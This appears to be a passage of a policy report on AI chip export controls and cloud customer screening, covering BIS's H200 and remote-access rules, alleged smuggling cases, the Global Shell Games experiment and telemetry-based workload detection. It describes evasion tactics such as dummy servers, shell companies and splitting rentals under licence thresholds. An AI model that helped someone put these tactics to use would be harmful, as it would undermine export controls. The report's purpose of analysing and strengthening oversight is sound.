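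So in this example, an honest chipmaker's clean record covers one of the five transfers. The record still has some value, since a dishonest chipmaker could supply smugglers on a much larger scale. But another government would learn very little from it about whether the chips stayed in Malaysia.

### The conditions on H200 sales to China

BIS can also require a seller to investigate even when nothing looks suspicious. It did this for Nvidia's H200 in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. Until then, BIS had presumed that it would refuse licences to sell such chips to China. It now considers applications case by case if the seller makes a series of certifications.

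The rule applies to chips below two technical limits. Their "total processing performance", which is speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, must be below 21,000. Their memory bandwidth must be below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is below both limits, with a total processing performance of roughly 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second.

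A seller can certify some of the required facts from its own records. Nvidia can count the H200s it has shipped to American customers, and it must report the number because total shipments to China may not exceed half of that amount, measured in processing performance. It must also show that the exports won't delay any American order for its advanced chips. Finally, it must certify that the exports won't divert factory capacity from chips for American users, but that depends partly on how TSMC plans its production.

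The buyer holds most of the other facts the seller needs. The seller must describe the buyer's physical security and customer-screening procedures, confirm that no military user will receive the chips or access them remotely, and list the intended remote users from China, Macau and six other countries. If the buyer rents out computing power, the seller must also verify that nobody will give undisclosed users the weights (the learned numerical values) of models trained on the chips. It may do this "through the ultimate consignee, if necessary", which in practice probably means asking the buyer.

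These certifications change the seller's legal position but do little to help it tell whether a data centre operator in China is lying. In an ordinary sale without red flags, the seller can rely on the customer's word and need not ask for more. Under the H200 rule, it must ask for more information, submit the answers to BIS, and correct them if they stop being true.

The only independent check BIS requires is a test of samples from every shipment, in which an American laboratory with no stake in the deal apart from its fee confirms that the chips are no more powerful than the seller declared. The rule does not require an outsider to examine the buyer, although BIS promises to confirm the relevant certifications routinely by whatever methods it thinks appropriate. BIS expected the change to add about 100 applications and 28.3 hours of paperwork a year, or about 17 minutes per application.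 Agencies' paperwork estimates are often unrealistic, but this one gives little reason to think BIS expected applicants to investigate Chinese data centres in depth.

The rule eases only direct exports from the United States, a route that lets Washington take a share of the price. A Chinese company that wants the same H200s for a data centre in Malaysia still faces a presumption of refusal. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, argued in its announcement that controlled sales to China would strengthen the American technology industry.

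More negotiation followed before BIS licensed sales in May. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026) describes Teter's testimony about this period. He said that in early 2026 Kessler sent him proposed security conditions for the H200 sales. Teter shared them with Chinese companies including Alibaba and ByteDance, collected their edits, and, at Kessler's request, presented their position on a call with several American agencies. The Chinese companies also asked Nvidia to sell through two intermediaries, Maginfra and New Matrix, that press reports had linked to smuggling. When asked about those reports, Teter questioned whether preventing diversion within China mattered.

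This is the Republican majority's summary of a closed interview, under a headline about "Chinese Military Companies" helping write American conditions, so it needs some caution. Regulators often ask an industry whether a draft rule is workable, and the summary doesn't show that BIS accepted any of the edits. Still, Nvidia was passing the buyers' objections to the agency that relies on Nvidia to restrain those buyers. Teter's doubt about diversion within China is more worrying. The rule bars military users, and most of those BIS has in mind are presumably in China, so much of what a seller would have to prevent is diversion within the country.

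### Chip factories

A chip factory makes what its customer has designed, and the customer may lie about what the chip is for, so BIS tells factories to look at the chip itself. A factory has a red flag if it knows that it is making a chip for a company headquartered in China (or another D:5 country) and that the finished product will contain more than 50 billion transistors along with high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use.

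Under BIS's method, the factory estimates a chip's transistor count by multiplying the transistor density of its manufacturing process by the chip's area. A chip with 100 million transistors per square millimetre and an area of 800 square millimetres has an estimated 80 billion transistors, well over the limit of 50 billion. The method tends to overestimate, so the factory can rely on a result below the limit. If the result is borderline, it can count more exactly from the design file. If the factory knows that several of its chips will go into one package, it must add their counts together.

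A separate BIS rule from January 2025 goes further by requiring factories outside China to presume that a chip made with an advanced process is a controlled AI chip, unless an approved designer or packaging company vouches for it or its transistor count is low enough. The factories must also report to BIS on their dealings with some designers. The presumption reverses the usual arrangement, in which a seller may believe its customer until something looks wrong. It is easier to impose on factories than on resellers, because there are very few advanced factories and each has the design before it makes the chip.

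The government can add or withdraw a seller's duties quickly. In September 2025 BIS required sellers who knew that a foreign customer had an owner on the Entity List to determine the size of that owner's stake, or else get a licence if the listing required one. In November, after Trump and Xi agreed on a trade truce, BIS suspended this duty for a year, and Nvidia's compliance staff had no say in the decision.

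### China's draft controls

China has begun to develop its own controls, which would rely on Chinese firms. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would cover a company that deploys a restricted model overseas, but not one that lets foreigners use the model through a website or app. It exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

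A Chinese developer would first have to decide whether its technology is on the list, and whether enough of it is already public to qualify for the exemption. Nvidia's equivalent decision is easier because anyone with the right equipment can measure a chip's performance. Model weights are also harder to track than chips. A smuggled server has a serial number and can be in only one place at a time, but a customer who receives a model's weights can copy them without the developer noticing. Foreign governments would therefore have even less evidence for judging a Chinese developer's compliance than they have for judging a chipmaker's.

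### The Super Micro indictment

On 19 March 2026, American prosecutors unsealed charges against three men associated with Super Micro, one of the largest builders of AI servers. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* names them as Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun. Liaw was a senior vice president and board member, and Chang was a sales manager in Taiwan, according to the company's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026). The company is not a defendant. Police arrested Liaw and Sun, but Chang was still a fugitive when the Justice Department announced the charges.

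Prosecutors allege that the men arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to buy servers meant for China. Converge Digest reports that the operation involved about $2.5 billion in purchases during 2024 and 2025. Servers worth about $510 million allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

Super Micro's compliance staff checked on the servers. The indictment alleges that the conspirators filled warehouses with non-working replicas to deceive them. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) says the replicas were meant to convince auditors that the real machines had never left Southeast Asia. The Justice Department says there were thousands of dummy servers. The men then allegedly prepared a similar deception for a visit by Commerce Department officials in December 2025. Avellar and Grunewald add that the replicas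 carried the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

No court has found any of this to be true. If it is, a board member and a sales manager at the firm helped the buyer deceive people, including the firm's own auditors. BIS's guidance allows it to attribute an employee's knowledge, including a senior vice president's, to the company, but prosecutors charged the individuals instead. An outside government that relied on Super Micro's audits in 2025 would have depended on auditors who may have counted stickers on empty boxes. To check that the servers were real, it would have needed someone to switch them on.

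### Megaspeed

Nvidia blocked sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based technology company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of its chips, after becoming suspicious of it. Huang told the Senate committee on 3 December that Nvidia had looked into the shipments, and that the computers often stay in their boxes for weeks or months before a data centre installs them. He said that "at some point" Nvidia got the impression that Megaspeed did not want every box checked, according to an Associated Press report in The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Teter then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list, and told the House committee that he had ordered the block in October 2025.

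A customer that stops a seller from inspecting its boxes has raised a clear red flag, and BIS's procedure then allows the seller to refuse further sales. Huang says Nvidia did refuse. Whether it acted soon enough depends on when it first had reason to worry, which Huang dates only as "at some point."

The allegations go further than the evidence made public so far. Huang testified that Nvidia has complied with the export rules, has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China, and is still investigating. The Justice Department is also investigating, and *Nvidia's Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it has subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness. Brian Mast, who chairs the House committee, accused Huang of "willful blindness" after a closed interview in which Huang often said he didn't know or couldn't recall. *Nvidia lawyer 'absolutely'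 contradicted Jensen Huang* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Mast also said the testimony of Tim Teter, Nvidia's lawyer, contradicted Huang's. Nvidia replied that Teter's testimony built on Huang's. Mast's phrase is close to the legal test for knowledge, but he was talking to reporters, and only BIS or a court could make a finding.

A chip seller's chief executive should not have an undisclosed personal relationship with a current or former executive of a customer under suspicion, whatever the investigations find.

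According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's summary, Teter indicated that in 2025 he might not have treated a failure to locate as many as 50 Blackwell chips, Nvidia's most advanced at the time, as a sign of smuggling. There may be innocent reasons for this, since a company that has shipped tens of thousands of chips to one customer will sometimes lose track of a few in unopened boxes. Fifty chips fill only about six servers, but a smuggler who learned of such a tolerance could take out one small batch after another.

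In November Nvidia also blocked sales to companies connected with Alice Huang's network, but Teter indicated in his testimony that it may not have told the server builders who supply its products in Southeast Asia. If it didn't, a blocked customer could have ordered from one of them. The builders have their own duties under the export rules, but they can act only on red flags they know about.

### How many chips get through

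Nobody has a count of smuggled chips. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand to China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they had to model the number from press reports and other fragmentary evidence. The estimate covers only 2024 and is now dated.

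The Super Micro charges allow a rough check on the low end of that range. If an eight-chip server costs between $300,000 and $500,000, then $510 million buys 1,000 to 1,700 servers, or about 8,000 to 14,000 chips. The full $2.5 billion in purchases would buy 40,000 to 67,000 chips, but the $510 million is what prosecutors specifically describe as diverted in those few weeks. If the allegations are true, a single group moved about as many chips in under a month as the lowest estimate gives for all of 2024. An estimate of 10,000 a year now looks too low, although the alleged diversion was in a different year and the server prices are guesses.

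The top of the range is much harder to test because estimates depend on press reports, which cover only the smuggling that has been detected. Sellers could help by publishing how many orders they refuse and how many delivered chips they could not locate. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether sellers' screening stops most smugglers or only the clumsy ones.

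## Customer screening by cloud providers

Customer screening at a cloud provider has four parts: identity, beneficial ownership, purpose and continuing review. A beneficial owner is a person who controls a company, whatever name is on its registration papers. American anti-money-laundering rules also count anyone who owns at least 25 percent of the company, along with anyone who exercises substantial control over it. Providers need continuing review because a customer's owners or plans may change during the rental.

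A chip seller can't do the review because, as Avellar and Grunewald note, its checks work only before export. Yet until November 2026, American law required much less of cloud providers than of chip sellers.

### A scheme borrowed from banking

The most detailed early plan came from Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They started from the duties of American banks, which must identify customers and their beneficial owners, look harder at risky ones, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity to the Treasury. Their version for clouds would work roughly like this:

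1. The government sets a threshold in total computing operations. Egan and Heim suggested starting at about the amount used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time.
2. The provider adds up each customer's chip-hours from its billing records and converts them to operations, with warnings at, say, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold.
3. Before a customer crosses the threshold, the provider collects its incorporation papers, the names of its directors and its owners' identity documents, and checks them against government registries. It also asks what the customer is doing and whether it will sublet the chips.
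4. The provider reports any customer that fits a "high-risk" profile. Signs might include unclear funding, a board with close ties to a country of concern, or a request for far more computing than the best current models need.
5. The government can order the provider to pause or stop the service.

Egan and Heim thought customer screening would burden few customers, because most use either far less computing than the threshold or far more. In 2023 only a handful of models would have reached the threshold. A threshold fixed at that level would cover many more today, so the government would have to keep adjusting it.

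They opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers, partly because a provider keeps control of a chip it rents out. A ban might also push Chinese developers toward other countries' clouds. They wanted to require a licence only for organisations on the Entity List that rented more than the threshold. The provider's control over rented chips is a good argument for renting over selling, but the argument assumes the provider knows who is renting.

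Banking's own record is mixed. Regulators did not enforce the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and most banks did not comply. Reports rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston. Customers also began breaking up cash transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit, a practice called structuring that is now a crime.

The costs also fall much more heavily on firms than on the government. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022. The 2024 federal budget gave $229 million to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, the Treasury office that runs the system, so firms spent about $180 for each dollar of the office's budget. Other agencies also supervise banks, so the true ratio is lower, but the comparison still gives some idea of how much work a government can shift to firms.

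### Renting chips that a buyer may not import

Chinese companies could rent chips they could not import because export rules apply when a chip moves or changes hands, and renting one involves neither. Guidance from May 2026 confirmed that their foreign subsidiaries also need a licence to receive advanced chips (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities*, 2026), but the subsidiaries could usually rent the same chips without one.

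In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company, had bought about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for a data centre in Jakarta, where INF Tech, a Shanghai AI company, was to use them. The seller was a California server company part-owned by Inspur, a Chinese firm on the Entity List. Every company involved could say it was following the rules, and the newspaper found no violation.

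The other case, from June 2025, involved Chinese engineers who flew to Kuala Lumpur with suitcases full of hard drives. They loaded the data onto about 300 rented Nvidia servers, trained their models, and flew home with the results. Their employer had first signed the rental agreement through a subsidiary in Singapore. When Singapore began scrutinizing such deals, the employer reportedly set up a Malaysian company with local directors instead, so a provider that checked only registration papers would have seen a Malaysian customer.

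Both rentals, like most others of this kind, were apparently lawful at the time, unless someone involved knew the models were meant for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that BIS was trying in August to map how Chinese firms legally rented chips abroad, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice. The suspicion about Megaspeed is different because officials think the company may have passed on the chips themselves, which would have needed a licence.

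Chinese companies saw the gap closing. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) summarises a Reuters report of 12 November, in which three unnamed people said that some companies had contacted data centres abroad to reserve capacity and that smaller laboratories were considering similar steps in South-East Asia.

### Early attempts to close the gap

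In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out the Biden administration's plan for American cloud providers to identify foreign customers. The rule would also have required providers to verify those customers' beneficial owners, make foreign resellers do the same, and certify every year that they and their resellers were complying. Providers would have had to drop any reseller that failed to fix problems within 30 days.

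A second part would have given providers 15 days to report that a foreign customer was training a large AI model that might help with cyberattacks. Welch (2024), in *Can BIS Control the Cloud?*, points out that the proposal defined such a model only by features such as having at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), not by the computing it needed. A provider can't count parameters from a billing record. Commerce could also have ordered providers to restrict particular customers or whole countries, but providers would have had 180 days to comply, which is long enough to finish many training runs.

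The proposal seems to have lapsed. Trump's revocation of the 2023 executive order removed the basis for the training reports, and there is no sign that Commerce ever issued the rest of the proposal in final form, even though the identification duty rested on an order Trump signed in 2021. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that the revoked order still showed that reporting by cloud providers is feasible. That seems too generous, since the reporting duty apparently never took effect.

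In May 2025, BIS tried a narrower approach with a policy statement on AI training. The statement covered the case described earlier, in which a seller knows that a cloud provider will train a military model for a Chinese company, and added that foreign firms doing such training could end up on the Entity List. *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* describes that month's guidance as a shift toward helping companies monitor themselves. But the statement did not require anyone to screen cloud customers, and a provider seldom knows what a customer will do with a model, so an honest provider could have complied without changing much.

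Congress has considered a broader power. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026) reports that the debate lasted less than 14 minutes and that the bill authorises no new money. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, where The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* still lists it. Bot Mutiny also described it as pending in mid-November.

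The *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would let BIS regulate a foreign person's use of controlled chips over a network if the Commerce Secretary finds that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. It covers access on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis". Export law usually tests for knowledge, so honest but careless sellers mostly avoid liability. The word "negligent" could therefore matter a great deal to a provider with sloppy screening. The bill does not lower the standard for criminal guilt. It also doesn't specify what providers must check, so BIS would have to do that in a later regulation.

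In June 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a smaller bill, the Cloud Security Act, which would allow cloud providers to report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department voluntarily, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). The bill suggests that the law required little of providers at the time, since allowing voluntary reports would have little point if they already had to report.

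### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), without waiting for the Senate to act. The rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing to companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS will consider applications case by case.

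BIS sets the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure it also uses for the H200. An H200 has a score of about 15,800, so about 760 of them, or 95 eight-chip servers, would reach the threshold. Running continuously at a realistic speed, 760 H200s could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 38 days and 10²⁵ in a little over a year. INF Tech's chips in Jakarta would total about seven times the threshold.

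This threshold measures how much capacity Chinese customers have at one time, whereas Egan and Heim wanted to measure the total computing a customer had used. A capacity threshold is easier to apply because the provider knows the capacity when it signs the contract. But Chinese customers could rent 700 H200s for several years without triggering the rule, while renting 800 for a single week would need a licence.

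Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the rule still applies to chips after they are delivered. A data centre that bought its chips for local customers and later takes on Chinese ones needs a licence for the change of use, even if it was not a party to the original export. Capacity at several sites counts together if their operator has networked them to work as one. Data centres that already had Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat, like a chipmaker's refusal of the next order, has little force against a company that already has enough chips.

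The rule makes customer screening a legal duty for the first time in this area. It requires data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence", including on any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. But whether a customer needs a licensed provider depends on where it is headquartered. A start-up with Chinese founders and investors that has moved its headquarters and parent company to Singapore may well fall outside the rule, and a provider would have to decide whether the move was real.

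The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the supplier files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). In the earlier example, 100 servers travelled from California through Singapore to Kuala Lumpur and needed no licence at any step before the smuggling, but every step after the first sale would now need one.

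| Arrangement | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-owned data centre in Malaysia buys H200s | Licence | Licence |
| Malaysian data centre buys H200s and rents 2,000 to Chinese companies | Usually no licence | Licence to buy them, and BIS must approve the Chinese use |
| Malaysian data centre buys H200s and rents 300 to Chinese companies | Usually no licence | Licence to buy them, none for the rental |
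| Data centre in Virginia rents 2,000 H200s to a Chinese company | Usually no licence | Probably still none |

The rule does not cover the Virginia case because BIS wrote it for chips abroad, and a chip that stays in Virginia is not exported. The Remote Access Security Act would cover that case. The rule also exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. A provider therefore has to tell whether a Chinese customer is ranking videos or training a general-purpose model. Both may run on identical machines, and the customer has an obvious reason to claim the exempt use.

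BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen BIS issue a rule it hadn't written. The rule is just as binding, but BIS has to answer providers' questions about it and may know less than usual about what the drafters meant. Morrison Foerster reports that the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier rentals. Deals that looked lawful in 2025 may therefore still end up in court.

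Some chip sellers have reportedly gone further than the rule requires. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, relays a CNBC report that they have told neoclouds, the newer cloud companies that specialise in AI chips, not to expect any chips if any of their capacity goes to Chinese firms. The rule's new control on data centres allows up to 12 million units without a licence. A seller can't easily check whether a neocloud stays under that limit, so a flat ban is simpler and probably safer for the seller. This extra strictness is self-regulation, so another government should not count it as part of the American commitment.

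BIS has also put some of the burden on other governments. It says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tighter chip controls. Malaysia could therefore face these measures if a private data centre in Johor screens its customers inadequately.

### Data centres that BIS approves in advance

In 2024, BIS made data centres eligible for Validated End User status, which lets suppliers ship to an approved operator without a licence for each shipment. The inventory logs that approved operators must keep are more useful than export filings in one respect, because they show how many chips a company has now. Export filings, as Avellar and Grunewald point out, show how many it has received over time.

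An inventory of chips doesn't show who is using them over a network. An operator could account for every machine in the building while a barred developer in Shenzhen used half of them. To verify a pledge about remote access, BIS would also need customer records and a way to check that the names in them belonged to real customers.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have changed this programme. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes new versions of the status and baseline security duties that were to start in January 2026. BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule, and the November rule formally rescinds it. Advance approval may still become more attractive, because data centres in five more countries need licences for their chips.

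### Resellers, shell companies and divided orders

A chip seller can check a customer's location more easily than a cloud provider can, because chips have to be delivered. The seller can ask for an address, look up the building and check whether the site has enough electricity. A cloud customer needs only an account and an internet connection. Its network address may suggest a location, but the customer can route its traffic through another country for a few dollars a month.

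Egan and Heim note that an order for thousands of connected chips usually involves a sales team, a negotiated contract and some check that the customer can pay. A provider that signs a contract worth tens of millions of dollars therefore has plenty of chances to ask questions. But the customer who signs may be renting the chips for another company to use.

Resellers can make it hard for a cloud provider to know who is using its machines. A large provider may rent a block of machines to a smaller company, which divides it among its own customers. The provider sees only one account with steady, heavy use. The 2024 proposal would have made American providers responsible for their foreign resellers' customer checks, and Egan and Heim propose that providers ask customers about subletting. The November rule also covers indirect access, but a provider can't act on subletting it doesn't know about,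 and a reseller that wants to keep a Chinese customer has little reason to disclose it.

Shell companies can hide a customer's identity even when there is no reseller. Welch points out that a foreign customer who can afford a leading training run can also afford to buy false identity papers and set up companies. Egan and Heim hoped that a new American register of beneficial owners, due to start in January 2024, would help. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so providers can no longer expect the register to show who is behind a new Delaware company.

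A customer can also split its work among providers. Suppose a Chinese developer wants 2,800 H200s and rents 700 from each of four unrelated data centres with no other Chinese customers. Each data centre provides about 11 million units, which is under the threshold. All four can screen the developer perfectly, record its real name and owner, and still find no reason to seek a licence for the rental. This is also structuring, but the developer may not be breaking a rule.

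Training a single large model is fastest on chips with very quick connections between them, so four separate sites are a poor substitute for one big one. But a developer can easily divide smaller experiments among sites, or the work of running a finished model for users. The threshold therefore probably hinders a Chinese laboratory's largest training runs more than its other work.

Providers could catch some of this by comparing customer lists. They mostly don't, because the lists are commercially valuable and American competition law restricts what rivals may tell each other. Egan and Heim suggest official guidance on what the law permits, and a technique called private set intersection, which lets two companies identify shared customers without revealing the others. The technique would work well against a developer that uses its own name, but to catch one that uses shell companies, providers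 would also have to share accurate information about who owns their customers.

### The Global Shell Games experiment

Most evidence about whether firms check customers' identities comes from the firms themselves or from scandals. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested this more directly in *Global Shell Games* (2014) by posing as customers and asking for companies that nobody could trace to them.

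The researchers studied corporate service providers, the firms that set up companies for clients. Under the standards of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that writes anti-money-laundering rules, countries should ensure that authorities can find out who owns a company. In practice, the firm forming the company should ask for reliable identification. Nearly every government has promised to apply these standards, and the researchers wanted to know whether the firms followed them.

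They sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 firms in 182 countries. The supposed senders were consultants who wanted to set up a company and keep their identity confidential. In the baseline version, the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. The researchers randomly assigned firms to receive variations:

- Some emails mentioned the FATF standards and their identification requirements.
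- Some also mentioned legal penalties for breaking them.
- Some offered to pay extra for confidentiality.
- Some suggested a risk of corruption, with a consultant on government contracts in a very corrupt country, or of terrorist financing, with a consultant to Islamic charities from a country linked to terrorism.

The researchers sent each firm more than one email, months apart and from different aliases. They recorded whether the firm replied, whether it refused, and what identification it asked for. A firm complied fully if it asked for certified documents, such as a notarised copy of a passport, and partly if it accepted an ordinary copy. The researchers did not buy the companies. Because they assigned the emails at random, they could attribute differences in the replies to the emails' wording rather than to the kind of firm that received them.

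In 48 percent of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 percent it did not ask for any identity documents. Mentioning penalties or the international standards made no detectable difference. Offering extra money made firms less likely to ask for certified documents. Fewer firms replied to the terrorism emails, but some that did were willing to set up an untraceable company.

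To many people's surprise, firms in tax havens such as the Cayman Islands were much more likely to follow the rules than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Firms in developing countries also did better than those in rich ones. Kenya was the only country where incorporation services made it easier to get an untraceable company than in the United States.

The researchers explain the results mainly by domestic regulation. Rich countries had spent years pressing tax havens to clean up, and many havens responded by licensing and inspecting the firms that form companies. The United States helped write the international standards but at the time did little to impose them on its own incorporation services, so an American firm that asked for no identification was often breaking no American law. The low compliance in the United States was partly the firms' failure and partly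 the government's failure to make its commitment binding on them.

Applying the 48 percent figure to cloud providers would be a mistake. Forming a company may cost a few hundred or a few thousand dollars, and a small firm can do it after a few emails. Renting a thousand AI chips costs far more, and the largest providers have compliance departments and much to lose in a dispute with Washington. A cloud provider can also review the same customer again a month later. Smaller resellers are probably more like the firms in the experiment, although nobody seems to have published a similar test of resellers or large providers.

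The results about money and domestic rules are more likely to carry over to cloud providers. If a small premium weakens identity checks on a cheap product, a large contract could do the same at a neocloud with unpaid loans and idle chips. And if quoting an international standard to firms doesn't change what they do, a treaty that only required states to have cloud customers screened might not do much until each state wrote the duty into its own law and punished firms for ignoring it. A foreign government should be equally careful about trusting a country's cloud providers because the country is rich, well governed or helped write the rules. The same reasoning would have led it to trust American incorporation services over Cayman ones, although the Cayman services were better at checking identities.

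The finding that these firms offered untraceable companies applies directly to cloud providers, because a barred developer could use such a company to get past their screening. A provider that asks for incorporation papers can receive genuine ones from a firm that never asked who its client was. The experiment also measured only whether firms asked for documents, not whether they would have spotted a forgery, so even the firms that complied may have been easier to fool than their replies suggest.

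## What a cloud provider can see and stop when it sets usage limits

Even after checking a customer's documents, a provider may have to limit how much computing the customer uses or what the customer uses it for. Providers can enforce a limit on the amount almost automatically, because customers can't use chips that the provider hasn't allocated to them. A limit on what the computing is used for works only if someone finds out what the customer is doing, and the provider's records often don't show that.

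### Counting operations

Heim and colleagues call the measurement of a customer's total computing "compute accounting". Avellar and Grunewald give a formula that a provider could apply to each customer:

operations = peak speed of one chip × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in use. Suppose a developer rents 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and trains a model on them for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) at 40 percent utilisation. The training run uses 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ × 10⁴, or about 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

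The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and places extra duties on its developer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists this threshold as in force. The developer in the example would finish training at three times the threshold. The same chips would need about 290 days to reach the revoked American order's reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

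European regulators depend on the developers' own figures. In the earlier survey of hardware mechanisms, Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical way to check such figures. A cloud provider's count could serve as that check, at least for developers that rent their chips.

The provider already has the number of chips and the hours from its billing records, but utilisation is harder to determine. The run in the example comes to 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations at 30 percent utilisation and 3.9 × 10²⁵ at 50 percent. Peak speed also depends on the number format. An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a provider that assumes the wrong format could be off by a factor of two. It can narrow its estimate by reading the chips' internal counters or measuring their power use.

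The provider doesn't need this precision for most customers. A customer who rents 1,000 of these chips for 90 days can't perform more than 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations even at full speed, so the provider can rule out a run above the European threshold from the number of chips and the length of the rental alone.

Avellar and Grunewald propose that providers add up each customer's use, compare the sum with all the chip-hours they billed, and report the results to BIS or an accredited auditor twice a year. They rate the method moderately effective and fairly invasive. The reports would be too slow to stop a training run, since the developer in the example could start and finish one between reports. The reports would better suit a licence condition, such as a cap on how much computing a foreign provider may sell to non-American customers, which is the use Avellar and Grunewald mainly have in mind.

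Heim and colleagues recommend recording how fast a customer can compute as well as how much it computes in total. A developer might do the first half of a training run with one provider and the second half with another, so that neither sees a total above the threshold. But each provider would see the developer renting enough chips to reach the threshold in a few months. BIS's November threshold would cover the developer at both providers if the developer were Chinese and the data centres were abroad.

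### Training or running a model

The total computing power a customer uses doesn't show what it was used for. With 10,000 chips for 90 days, a company could train one large model, train a dozen smaller ones, or run a finished model for its users, which engineers call inference. The European threshold counts only training. To apply it, a provider would therefore need to work out what type of job the machines are doing, which is called workload classification.

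Heim and colleagues sorted the available evidence by how close it comes to the customer's own work:

| Record | What it helps to show | Can the customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips rented and hours billed | The most computing the customer can have done | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Whether many machines are working on one job, and roughly what kind | Yes, probably by slowing the job |
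| Activity of each chip and its memory | The type of job and a closer count of operations | Yes, probably by slowing the job |
| Code, data and settings | What the model is and what it is learning | Providers don't normally collect this |

A very large training run keeps thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with regular traffic among them and little traffic to the internet. A chatbot service exchanges data over the internet all day, and its load tends to rise and fall with the number of people using it.

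Recent experiments suggest that identifying training takes much less evidence than this when nobody is hiding anything. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took nine routine readings a second, such as power, temperature and memory use, from nine models of Nvidia chip. Over 1,404 runs, their classifier told training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy. The readings don't slow the chip or expose the customer's code or data.

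In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) identified the type of work running on a single H200 GPU using only the electric current flowing into it. They clamped a probe around its power cables and made five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, including on models that were not in its training data.

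These figures are impressive, but a provider would still get many false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the runs that were not training. Suppose a provider hosts 10,000 honest non-training jobs and 100 secret training runs in a month. At the same error rates, it would catch about 99 of the secret runs and flag about 306 honest jobs, so about three in four flags would be wrong. A flag would be reason enough to question the customer, but poor grounds for closing its account.

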